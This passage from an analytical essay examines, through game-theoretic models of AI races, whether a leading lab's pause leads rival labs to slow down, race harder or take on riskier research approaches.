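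This happens because the other labs become more likely to win when one drops back. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But in a field of three or more, each of them also moves closer to an even chance of winning, where an extra month's lead changes the odds most. That gives them a reason to speed up, which outweighs the reason to slow down when the prize is small.

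In Gan's main scenario, three labs each spend half their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops this research, the other two cut their share to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan's formula gives 61% if the other two carry on as before, so their response accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points. The rest comes from the first lab's own slowdown. A rule that made all three labs slow down as much as the first would cut the chance to 6%. The scenario rests on forecasters' judgments, and Gan holds safety spending fixed, so his labs can respond only by changing their speed.

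### Changing what rivals and governments think possible

Restraint can also influence rivals by changing what they believe about each other. Game theorists distinguish two kinds of race that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so a self-interested rival will race even if the leader holds back. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears the other will.

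Suppose a follower values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2 and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 5 instead, the follower should race even if it is certain the leader will hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the first set of payoffs for AI. Which set is right depends on how rivals weigh the danger of AI against the value of winning, and a leader that stops for safety reasons might change their minds about the danger.

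A reader replying to Stein-Perlman's case against slowing down alone argued that people doubt AI companies' warnings because the companies keep building the thing they warn about. If a leading company shut down its own research, its warnings would be much harder to dismiss, and policies that had seemed unrealistic might become possible. The reader added that a country that stopped first would likewise show other governments that it was serious, because stopping is a sacrifice. The reader did not go as far as saying that a shutdown would be a good idea.

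The reader also doubted that others would always take the leader's place, since other researchers might have neglected language models for years if OpenAI had not bet heavily on them. Stein-Perlman agreed that the politics were complicated, but he thought language models had become so promising that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all disappeared, others would replace them after a year or two. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026, so replacing them would probably take less time now.

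Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that competitors can hold back without a treaty or a world government. Nobody has to enforce a ban on eating sand, because people know it would do them no good. If dangerous AI would destroy whoever built it, developers who understood this would have no reason to build it, so widespread recognition of the danger might be enough to hold them back.

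Grace writes that societies often slow down valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and Grace thinks it would make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

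Grace offered these cases as reasons to take slowing down seriously, but had no strong view on whether to do it. The cases make it harder to argue that a follower must pursue any technology that offers an advantage. But a country that falls behind in human genetics has decades to catch up. In AI, a rival might fear that a few months' delay would permanently keep it from first place, which makes waiting for a norm to form much riskier.

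### Restraint as weakness or opportunity

A follower may also mistake a pause for a sign that the leader has hit a technical problem, or see a chance to take first place that the leader didn't intend to give. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much power was at stake. In a tight race, each would be tempted to break away and would fear that a rival was about to.

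*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme version of this worry. In what it calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Nations prefer a slim chance of survival as the first mover to none as the follower, so a leader that pauses gives up the better position. This conclusion depends on the winner getting nearly everything. The paper also finds that sharing the gains would weaken the incentive to go first, so a leader could make its pause more reassuring by offering its rivals a share of its later gains.

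How followers respond to a delayed release may depend on how similar their technology is to the leader's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first leads firms to deploy too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are closely related. On this account, a follower that copies the leader's recipe may gamble less in its research but have more reason to rush its release. Firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. If the leader holds its model back, followers that were waiting to see how it behaved have to wait longer or go first.

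Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, helps explain how a follower can exploit the leader's restraint and still become more careful. In his model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals can loosen its own and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. In equilibrium, all developers are equally reckless, and their level of recklessness depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

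In an example with two developers, a catastrophe would be ten times as bad for each as winning would be good. If a technology that is 10% more powerful has a 57% chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is 7%. It rises to 42% if the same advantage gives a 95% chance of winning.

In the second case, suppose that the leader binds itself to restrictions that limit it to half that risk, 21%. A numerical solution shows that the follower's best reply is to take only slightly more risk, 22%, because a small advantage is enough to win. The chance of catastrophe nearly halves, and the follower wins almost nine times out of ten. The follower takes advantage of the leader's restraint, but it also takes far less risk than before.

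The leader and the follower are both better off than in the equilibrium, because they fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win. But this works only if the leader can't change its mind. Once the follower has gone slightly further than the leader, the leader could match it without adding to the danger. A follower that expects this will loosen its restrictions more from the start, and both end up back at 42%. A leader that keeps the option of resuming whenever a rival gets close may therefore get little of the caution that a binding pause would produce.

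## The view that followers hardly adjust to what the leader does

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks that most AI developers' plans don't depend on the leader's pace, contrary to what the arguments so far assume. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he says that many developers either don't believe in the risks or don't mind running them. He thinks they would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, mainly from the loss of talent.

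TechCentral.ie reports in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) that Anthropic made a similar prediction in June 2026 while proposing that the world should have the option of a joint pause. Anthropic has money at stake, and so does Karnofsky, because his wife co-founded the company.

Some of Anthropic's rivals sound more willing to slow down than Karnofsky suggests. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. By September, AI executives were urging governments and one another to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements count against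 Karnofsky's account of what rivals want, but not against his prediction of what they would do if Anthropic stopped alone, because a company that would join a general pause may still ignore a pause by one competitor.

### What delay achieves if nobody reacts

Even if followers ignore the leader, its delay postpones dangerous AI, but by no more than its lead. Suppose the follower is six months behind and moves steadily along the leader's path. If the leader stops for three months, each new level of capability arrives three months later. If the leader stops for a year, the follower catches up after six months and then passes it, so new capabilities arrive only six months later. The rest of the pause changes which developer is ahead but adds no further delay.

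Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China relies on the same reasoning. The limit is much tighter for one company acting alone, because its nearest rival may be only weeks behind.

### Why a follower might always go at full speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a reason why a follower might already be moving as fast as it can. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed.

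There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, there is a chance of disaster at every moment, and that chance stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, research costs nothing, and each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

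Because the danger depends only on the more capable firm, a follower can raise its own capability and profit without adding to the risk until it reaches the frontier. Until then, it has no reason to go slower than full speed. If it keeps racing after that, it raises the frontier and endangers both firms.

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until its rival or safety catches up. A leader on the threshold moves at speed g, just fast enough to stay there. Once the firms are level, they both wait for safety if they are above the threshold, then advance together at speed g. But if safety is too far behind, waiting for it isn't worthwhile, and the leader races forever.

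Whether the firms pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms. They find three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. Racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing together, by enough to outweigh the danger.
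- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would both prefer to pace together, but each would still race against a rival that always races.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not. A leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

If α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0 when safety advances at half of full speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 when safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, because a firm that races then gains little over one that keeps pace with safety.

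### What happens after the follower catches up

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader moves at half speed to stay on the threshold while the follower races. The follower catches up at 0.30, and neither has taken any risk by then.

If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected future profit is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. If the follower slows down, the leader gains about 7%, according to the model's formulas.

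The follower goes at full speed until it catches up, whether it intends to stop once level or to overtake. The leader therefore can't tell which it will do from its speed while it is behind. The rivals Karnofsky describes, who would welcome the chance to overtake, might behave until then exactly like rivals who intend to stop.

Even when the follower keeps racing, the leader's slowdown makes the world somewhat safer. Once the follower catches up, the frontier is 0.1 lower than it would have been, which is the size of the original lead. The leader loses its advantage by slowing down, so a firm that cares only about profit would not do it.

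The claim that a follower's racing is harmless depends on both firms having the same safety threshold. In practice, a follower may know less about safety than the leader, or use less of what it knows. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but its safeguards were weak and it could help people carry out serious cyberattacks. If followers' models are dangerous at lower capability than the leader's, a follower that races adds risk long before it catches up.

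### Hidden progress and distrust

Companies often have stronger AI systems than the ones they have released. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, and that profit and danger come only from released systems. Both firms begin by pacing. If one secretly speeds up, it gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond.

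If the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, the firms can't sustain pacing at all. If it is at or above the upper boundary, they can sustain pacing however long the lag. If the effective hazard is at or above the lower boundary but the actual hazard never reaches the upper one, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. A higher hazard allows a longer lag because a firm gains less from secretly getting ahead when the technology is more dangerous. With the numbers above and a constant hazard for any firm above the threshold, the longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing is about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7.

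When progress is hidden, a follower that has caught up can't check whether the leader is still holding back, which makes it harder for the follower to match the leader's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could help rivals learn of progress sooner by reporting on models before release.

*Racing to Ruin* adds the question of trust. In this earlier model, a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and know that they are both rational, neither goes past the point where another step would not be worth the risk even if its rival had stopped.

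When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has. If they learn slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If each puts a high enough probability on this, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and would prefer to stop together. So the belief that rivals won't respond to restraint could keep everyone racing even if it is false.

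When trust is at an intermediate level, faster detection can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first, because it loses less by waiting. Both firms have a reason to stop at once only when detection is faster still.

### Followers that have given up

Research is free in both models, but frontier AI research is expensive. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a follower that has to pay for research may drop out. In the paper, two firms race for a patent, and one has a head start. Either firm could make a profit alone, but both would lose money if neither quit before the discovery.

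As a firm gains experience, it becomes more likely to make the discovery in any given month. The firm with the head start is therefore the first for which continuing would be profitable even against a competitor. From then on it won't quit, so the follower would lose money by staying. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the beginning, however small the head start.

A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of overtaking the leader. It might have that hope because the research has several stages and it could finish one first, or because the leader is slow to notice its progress. Firms that are nearly even then compete hard, while a firm that falls far enough behind gives up.

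A long pause by the leader could give the same hope to developers that had given up on the frontier and bring them back into the race. That would be a large response to delay. The hope of leading probably matters less to the companies now close behind Anthropic. They already earn money from models that are not quite the best, as the followers do in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, so they have a reason to stay in the race even if they never lead it.

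### How little rivals slow down in Gan's model

A follower with speed to spare may still respond only slightly to the leader. In Gan's model of competing labs, each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

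In his main scenario, the three racing labs finish in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would cut the share of compute that each uses for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, and they would finish in 69 months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 47%.

The labs race because each gains so much from arriving first. Gan measures the benefit of a month's delay by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, whereas a racing lab requires a reduction of at least 0.083. Almost all of the difference comes from the commercial prize for leading, and 0.005 of it comes from each lab counting only the third of the hazard that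 falls on itself.

The table shows what happens when only one lab slows down. The research shares and the chances of catastrophe are Gan's results. The finishing times and the chances of winning the prize follow from his formulas.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Its chance of the prize | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish after | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three slow equally |
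|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 33% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 15% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 1% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the rivals cut their research share by almost a third but finish only about two months later. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, and putting more of it into research has diminishing returns, so a moderate cut delays them only slightly. The lab that slows down has almost no chance left of winning the prize. Its slowdown alone achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that the same rule would bring if all three labs followed it.

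The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times one lab's business, which is the boundary between the rivals speeding up and slowing down, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the other two. If one lab almost stops, the other two are in something close to a two-lab race. By Gan's formula for the reward for speed, they then slow down if the prize is worth more than one lab's business and speed up if it is worth less.

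If the prize is worth one to three times as much as a lab's business, the rivals would speed up when the leader slows slightly but slow down when it stops almost completely. In the main scenario, even a nearly complete stop by the leader reduces the rivals' reward for gaining a month by only about 9%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a stronger case for rivals slowing down.

Gan's labs also respond when AI becomes safer. If safety research were 25% more productive, they would raise their research share from 50% to 61% and lose about a quarter of the benefit. A leader that used its pause to make safety research more productive, and shared the methods, could therefore cause its rivals to speed up.

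All these figures describe an illustrative scenario built on forecasters' judgments. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that they choose this share. The strong incentive to race is therefore partly an assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the labs would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value for a head start makes them choose to spend half of their compute on capability research.

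A follower in another country may respond even less: in Gan's separate two-country model, it runs at full speed unless an agreement binds it.

### Changing the approach without changing the speed

Karnofsky predicts that most rivals would keep racing, and Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's model both give reasons to expect this. But in both models, firms choose only how fast to go, and their speed determines their progress exactly. Chance determines whether a disaster happens and, in Gan's model, who wins the prize. Firms can't choose between a reliable research method and a riskier one, so neither model can show whether delay makes followers choose riskier methods.

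These models also can't show whether followers cut safety, because the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, and the labs in Gan's model always spend 5% of their compute on safety.

A follower that is already going as fast as it can may still respond to the leader's delay by changing how much risk it takes. A developer with spare chips can respond to a narrower gap by using them, but one whose chips are all busy can only reassign them, for example from a tested training method to an untried one, or from safety tests to training. Its spending and the number of chips in use would look the same from outside, even though the risk it was taking had changed a great deal.

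Gambling would also weaken Fudenberg and Koh's argument that a follower can race harmlessly until it reaches the frontier. In their example, the leader begins on the safety threshold at 0.20 and the follower begins at 0.10. With steady progress, the follower reaches 0.20 before going any higher, so it has a chance to stop there. If an untested idea took it straight from 0.10 to 0.25, the follower would overtake the leader and exceed the threshold by 0.05 without a chance to stop at the frontier.

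## A model of the follower's choice between safe and risky approaches

A model can show whether delay leads to more gambling only if it lets the follower choose how predictable its research will be, as firms can in Cabral's models. The model developed here gives an AI developer that choice. It is an illustration built from standard parts with invented numbers, not a published model of AI. The closest published model seems to be the one in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), which covers contests in general and lets a competitor make steady progress, gamble or drop out.

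### The follower's options

If the leader makes one month's worth of progress per month during four months of competition, a follower that starts one month behind needs more than five months' worth of progress to finish ahead. A follower that starts four months behind needs more than eight, and one that starts eight months behind needs more than 12. We call this threshold g. Each month that the leader stands still reduces g by one month for every follower.

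The follower chooses a research plan with a spread of s, which is the standard deviation of its progress, measured in months. Progress follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so it falls within one spread of the expected result about two-thirds of the time. The feasible frontier gives the best expected progress, m, at each spread:

m(s) = 4 + s − s²/4

| Spread (s) | Expected progress (m) |
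|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months |
| 1 | 4.75 months |
| 2 | 5 months |
| 3 | 4.75 months |
| 4 | 4 months |
| 6 | 1 month |

With a spread of zero, the follower copies a known recipe and makes exactly four months of progress. Some uncertain ideas are better than this on average, so expected progress rises with the spread until it peaks at a spread of 2. Beyond that, the follower has used up its promising ideas and is moving chips to long shots, which lower its average progress but raise its chance of an exceptional result.

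The follower wants only to be ahead at the end of the four months. Its chance is Φ(z), where

z = (m(s) − g)/s

and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. It is 16% at z = −1, 50% at z = 0 and 84% at z = 1. So z measures how far the expected result is above the target, counted in spreads.

A follower that needs eight months' worth of progress to win cannot do so with a spread of zero. A spread of 2 gives it the most progress on average, but only a 7% chance of winning. A spread of 4 lowers its average progress by a month but raises its chance to 16%. At a spread of 6, its average progress is so much lower that its chance falls to 12%.

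### The steepest line

A graph with spread on the horizontal axis and expected progress on the vertical axis shows the follower's best choice. A straight line from height g on the vertical axis to any point on the frontier has slope (m(s) − g)/s, which is z. The follower therefore wants the line with the highest slope, which is the one that just touches the frontier.

The British economist A. D. Roy used the same construction in 1952 for an investor minimising the chance of a return below some floor. Cruz Rambaud, García Pérez and colleagues (2005), in *Theory of portfolios*, explain that Roy chose the portfolio with the steepest line from the floor to the frontier. He used Chebyshev's inequality, which puts an upper limit on the chance of falling short whatever the distribution, instead of assuming a normal one. The same portfolio makes that limit as low as possible. An investor usually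 sets the floor below the expected return, so the line slopes upwards, but the best line slopes downwards for a follower so far behind that its target is above anything it can expect to achieve.

For the frontier above, the best spread takes only a little algebra. Substituting m(s) into z gives

z = 1 − (g − 4)/s − s/4

The follower wants the two subtracted terms to be as small as possible in total. The first shrinks as the spread grows and the second grows with it. Their product is always (g − 4)/4, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting (g − 4)/s equal to s/4 gives

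s = 2√(g − 4)

for any g above 4. The best spread is 2 at g = 5, 4 at g = 8 and 5.7 at g = 12. If g is below 4, the known recipe is enough to win and the best spread is zero. So when gambling costs the follower nothing except expected progress, a shorter distance always means less of it.

This depends on the frontier bending downwards. Cruz Rambaud and colleagues point out that Roy's rule has no solution if the investor's floor is too high. On the usual portfolio frontier, an investor who can borrow without limit can always find a steeper line by borrowing more, so no line is tangent to the frontier. They solve the problem by capping the investor's debt. Something similar would happen to an AI follower whose frontier was m = 4 + s, with no shortage of good risky ideas. If it needed more than four months of progress, it would always choose the widest spread available, and a delay that left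 g above 4 would not change that choice.

### Why a follower can look reckless

Portfolio theory more often uses a mean-variance objective, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's work in the same year as Roy's. The investor maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance:

m − (k/2)s²

Here k measures how much the investor dislikes variance. A cautious investor has a positive k, and an investor with a k of zero cares only about the average.

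A follower trying to pass the leader has no fixed k, but near its best choice it behaves like an investor with k = (m − g)/s². At g = 4.25, its best spread is 1, its expected progress is 4.75, and k is 0.5, so it gives up some expected progress to make the result more certain. At g = 5, k is zero and it maximises expected progress. At g = 8, k is −0.25, so it acts as if variance were rewarded instead of penalised.

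The follower's aim is the same in all three cases. A laboratory that chooses long shots may therefore be no more reckless by temperament than the leader, and might behave exactly as the leader does if they swapped places. According to a well-known business story, the founder of FedEx once took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill. Blackjack loses money on average, but the company could not have paid the bill by keeping the $5,000.

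Biologists know a similar idea as the energy budget rule. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the experiment that began this research, in which yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one where the number varied around the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the constant feeder, while those short of energy preferred the variable one. A later version of the rule predicts that animals become indifferent between constant and variable options when their reserves are very low or very high.

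The evidence from animals is mixed, though. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food patches when they could travel quickly between patches. When long travel times made food scarcer, they showed no preference rather than seeking risk.

### When the follower gives up

In the model so far, a follower that is further behind always gambles more, however hopeless its position. That changes if gambling uses up the follower's own resources whether or not it succeeds. Untested ideas require experiments and use up investors' patience.

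Suppose finishing ahead is worth 1 to the follower and each unit of spread reduces its payoff by 0.02. The follower now chooses the spread s that maximises Φ(z) − 0.02s. The best spread has no neat formula, but it is simple to calculate. The follower can always choose a spread of zero, which avoids this reduction but cannot win when g is above 4.

| Distance (g) | Best spread, no cost | Best spread, with cost | Chance of winning, with cost | Prize won on average, minus cost |
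|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 34% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 15% | 0.08 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

At g = 10, the best available gamble has a spread of 3.8. It wins 6.4% of the time but costs 7.6% of the prize, so the follower is better off without it. This is the discouragement effect, in which a competitor that is very far behind stops trying. Fudenberg and Koh trace the idea to models of patent races from the 1980s.

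As g rises, the follower's spread grows to 3.8, then drops straight to zero at about g = 9.6. The follower therefore takes the most risk when it is only just willing to compete. If each unit of spread cost 0.01 instead of 0.02, the drop would come at about g = 11.

In this model, a follower that gives up returns to the known recipe. It can still train models, sell them and make four months' worth of progress in four months, but it no longer tries to pass the leader. In Liu's model, by contrast, a competitor that gives up leaves for good.

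In Liu's model, two competitors pay to stay in a contest that only the leader can finish. If both take the safe approach, they progress at the same speed, so the follower keeps paying but never catches up. The follower therefore takes the risky approach, however poor the odds, and drops out once the lead is large enough. If the risky approach has no variance, the follower drops out as soon as it is slightly behind.

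A bigger prize keeps Liu's follower in the contest for longer, but less than proportionally. Suppose the gamble is as good on average as steady progress, and the leader's expected prize per month is ten times the monthly cost of competing. Solving Liu's equations for this case shows that doubling the prize increases the lead at which the follower quits by about 30%. In a faster contest, the follower pays its costs for less time but also has less time to catch up, so the lead at which it quits first rises and then falls as the contest speeds up.

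The two models lead to different expectations about delay. In Liu's model, the follower's gamble has one fixed size, so narrowing the gap doesn't make the follower take less risk until it has caught up with the leader. Delay also couldn't bring back a follower that had already dropped out, although it could keep one from leaving. Which model fits AI better depends on what giving up involves. A company that goes back to copying the leader's methods can start gambling again within weeks, while one that has sold its chips and lost its researchers probably can't.

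The passage of time can discourage a follower, as can being far behind the leader. In *Chasing Contests* (2024), the follower works from the start but stops if it has had no breakthrough by a certain date. The leader can put off its own work, and then works without a break until the end. If effort is relatively burdensome for the follower, it stops before the leader was due to begin. A leader in that position delays because it is safe to, and its delay doesn't necessarily encourage the follower.

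Discouraging followers can make a race safer. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that developers who learn they are far behind may cede the prize to their opponent, which lowers the risk. *pause from behind losing heroically* explores a deliberate version, in which an AI developer that cannot win chooses to pause. Pausing would give up little at g = 12, because even the best free gamble wins only 3% of the time.

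### Three followers and a three-month delay

If the followers at g = 12, 8 and 5 are in the same industry and the leader stops advancing for three of the four months, their distances fall to 9, 5 and 2.

The last column of the table shows how much each follower would gain from an extra week (a quarter of a month) of progress, which it might get by skipping safety tests, for example. The figures assume that the follower adjusts its spread to match.

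| Follower starts | Distance | Spread | Chance of passing the leader | Value of an extra week, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months behind | 12 to 9 | 0 to 3.7 | 0% to 10% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 4 months behind | 8 to 5 | 3.5 to 1.8 | 15% to 50% | 1.8% to 5.8% |
| 1 month behind | 5 to 2 | 1.8 to 0 | 50% to 100% | 5.8% to 0% |

The delay halves the middle follower's gamble and ends the nearest one's. But the most distant follower, which had given up, now has a 10% chance and makes the largest gamble of the three. The sum of their spreads rises only slightly, from 5.3 to 5.5, so the delay mostly changes which followers gamble.

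A two-month delay would have done better by this measure. The distances would be 10, 6 and 3, the distant follower would stay out, the nearest would choose the safe approach, and the total spread would fall by half, to 2.6. At two and a half months, the distant follower would enter and the total would jump to 6.0, then fall again as the delay got longer. So as the delay grows, gambling can fall, rise sharply, then fall again, and a leader that doesn't know its rivals' costs can't tell what length of delay causes the jump.

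People can disagree about whether delay makes a rival more careful because delay can affect its research and its testing differently. The middle follower gambles half as much in its research as before, but a week gained by cutting safety is worth more than three times as much to it, so someone who looks only at its testing may think that delay made it less cautious.

*what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* considers a pause of the same length. Its writer expects the pause to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might be less inclined to, but the writer thinks there is little danger of their catching up significantly in three months. The model suggests that a pause could still change what these distant developers do, even if they remain unlikely to catch up, because raising the chance of success from almost nothing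 to 10% is enough to make a long shot worth attempting.

A leader might be able to keep the distant follower out of the race. At g = 9, the gamble is worth only 0.03 to the follower after costs, so a benefit worth slightly more than 3% of the prize, offered on condition that the follower doesn't race, would persuade it to stay out.

*IAEA Solution* (2022) models an arrangement of this kind, in which the leader shares some discoveries with laggards to deter them from racing. The arrangement can work even when nobody can verify compliance, and in some conditions where paying the laggards would not. The size of the gap is again critical. The nearest follower would be much harder to deter, because its gamble was already worth 0.46 before the delay.

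### Which assumptions lead to which view

The model most directly supports the view that delay reduces risk-taking when spread has no private cost and followers care only about being first. Delay then lowers the three followers' spreads from 5.7, 4.0 and 2.0 to 4.5, 2.0 and 0, which cuts the total by almost half. With a private cost, delay still reduces risk-taking by followers that were trying to overtake the leader before it slowed down.

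The opposite conclusion depends on followers that have given up but would return if the leader delayed. They must be close enough for the delay to make a gamble worthwhile, and still have the staff and chips to try one. An industry with one close rival and many distant ones fits this description better than one with several companies almost level. Delay can also lead followers to cut more safety work when none of them have given up, as with the middle follower above.

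Several different assumptions make followers ignore the delay:

- The follower earns money in proportion to its progress, whatever its rank. If spread is free, it always chooses a spread of 2, because that gives the highest average.
- The follower has few risky ideas or too little compute to try them. If its spread can't exceed 1.5 and costs nothing, it chooses 1.5 at every distance above about 4.6, so the delay affects only the nearest of the three.
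- The follower doesn't know that the leader has slowed down, so it acts on the old value of g.
- The follower is so far behind that it stays discouraged. A two-month delay leaves the follower at g = 12 exactly as it was.

A company can be in more than one of these positions. Most AI developers earn money from models that aren't the best while also hoping to lead, so they would give some weight to average progress and some to overtaking the leader. Delay should change how much they gamble in the same direction as in the model, but by less.

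So the disagreement is partly an empirical one about how far behind the followers are and what they want. Amodei's worry about Chinese projects and the hope for OpenAI in *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* could both be right, because they concern followers at different distances from the leader.

### What the model leaves out

The leader in this model follows a fixed schedule, so it never speeds up when a rival approaches, and it doesn't choose how risky its own approach is. In Liu's model, the leader competes with the follower and chooses its own approach. Liu finds that if the gamble is somewhat, but not much, better on average than steady progress, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to dropping out. At that point the leader is so far ahead that a failure is unlikely to cost it the lead, and a success may drive the follower out. Delay could therefore reduce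 the leader's gambling as well, by bringing the follower closer.

A follower would also gain less from a breakthrough if the leader learned of it at once. In a version of Gan's model, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, and the labs slow to the pace they would have agreed on together because none of them can get ahead. A follower there would have little reason to fund an approach that is unlikely to work. The model here assumes that the follower keeps its discoveries secret for four months. It also assumes that the follower's frontier stays where it is when the leader stops, although some of the follower's ideas may come from the leader.

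The assumption that each follower competes only with the leader has a larger effect on the results. After the three-month delay, the leader is one month past its starting point. The nearest follower started one month behind the leader and has made four months' worth of progress, so it is now three months past that point. The other two followers therefore have to beat the nearest follower instead of the leader. The middle follower needs seven months' worth of progress instead of five, and chooses a spread of 3.1. The distant follower needs 11 months' worth instead of nine, and stays out.

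By this calculation, the total spread falls from 5.3 before the delay to 3.1 after it. But the nearest follower would then face a 23% chance of losing to the middle one, and might not stick with the known recipe. Predicting the final outcome would require a full game-theoretic model of the three followers.

The formula s = 2√(g − 4) holds for any distribution, normal or not, that keeps its shape as it shifts and stretches, because the follower still wants the highest z. The shape does affect when followers give up. The follower in the model quits when it needs a result about 1.43 spreads above its average, which has a 7.6% chance under a normal distribution. The chance could be lower if the same spread came from rarer but more extreme breakthroughs. For example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives 4.5%, so the follower would quit at a shorter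 distance.

Real research plans may not keep the same shape either. A developer might have only two options, such as the tested method and the untested idea with a one-in-five chance of seven months' worth of progress. It would then switch abruptly between them, so a small delay could matter a great deal or not at all. Four months is also a short horizon. A developer whose gamble fails can try again, and a patient one might prefer to catch up slowly.

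The most serious simplification is using spread as a measure of danger. A wide spread at a distant follower may be less dangerous than the same spread at a company near the frontier, because even an unusually good result at the distant follower may produce a model weaker than those already in use. It could be more dangerous if the distant follower has worse safeguards.

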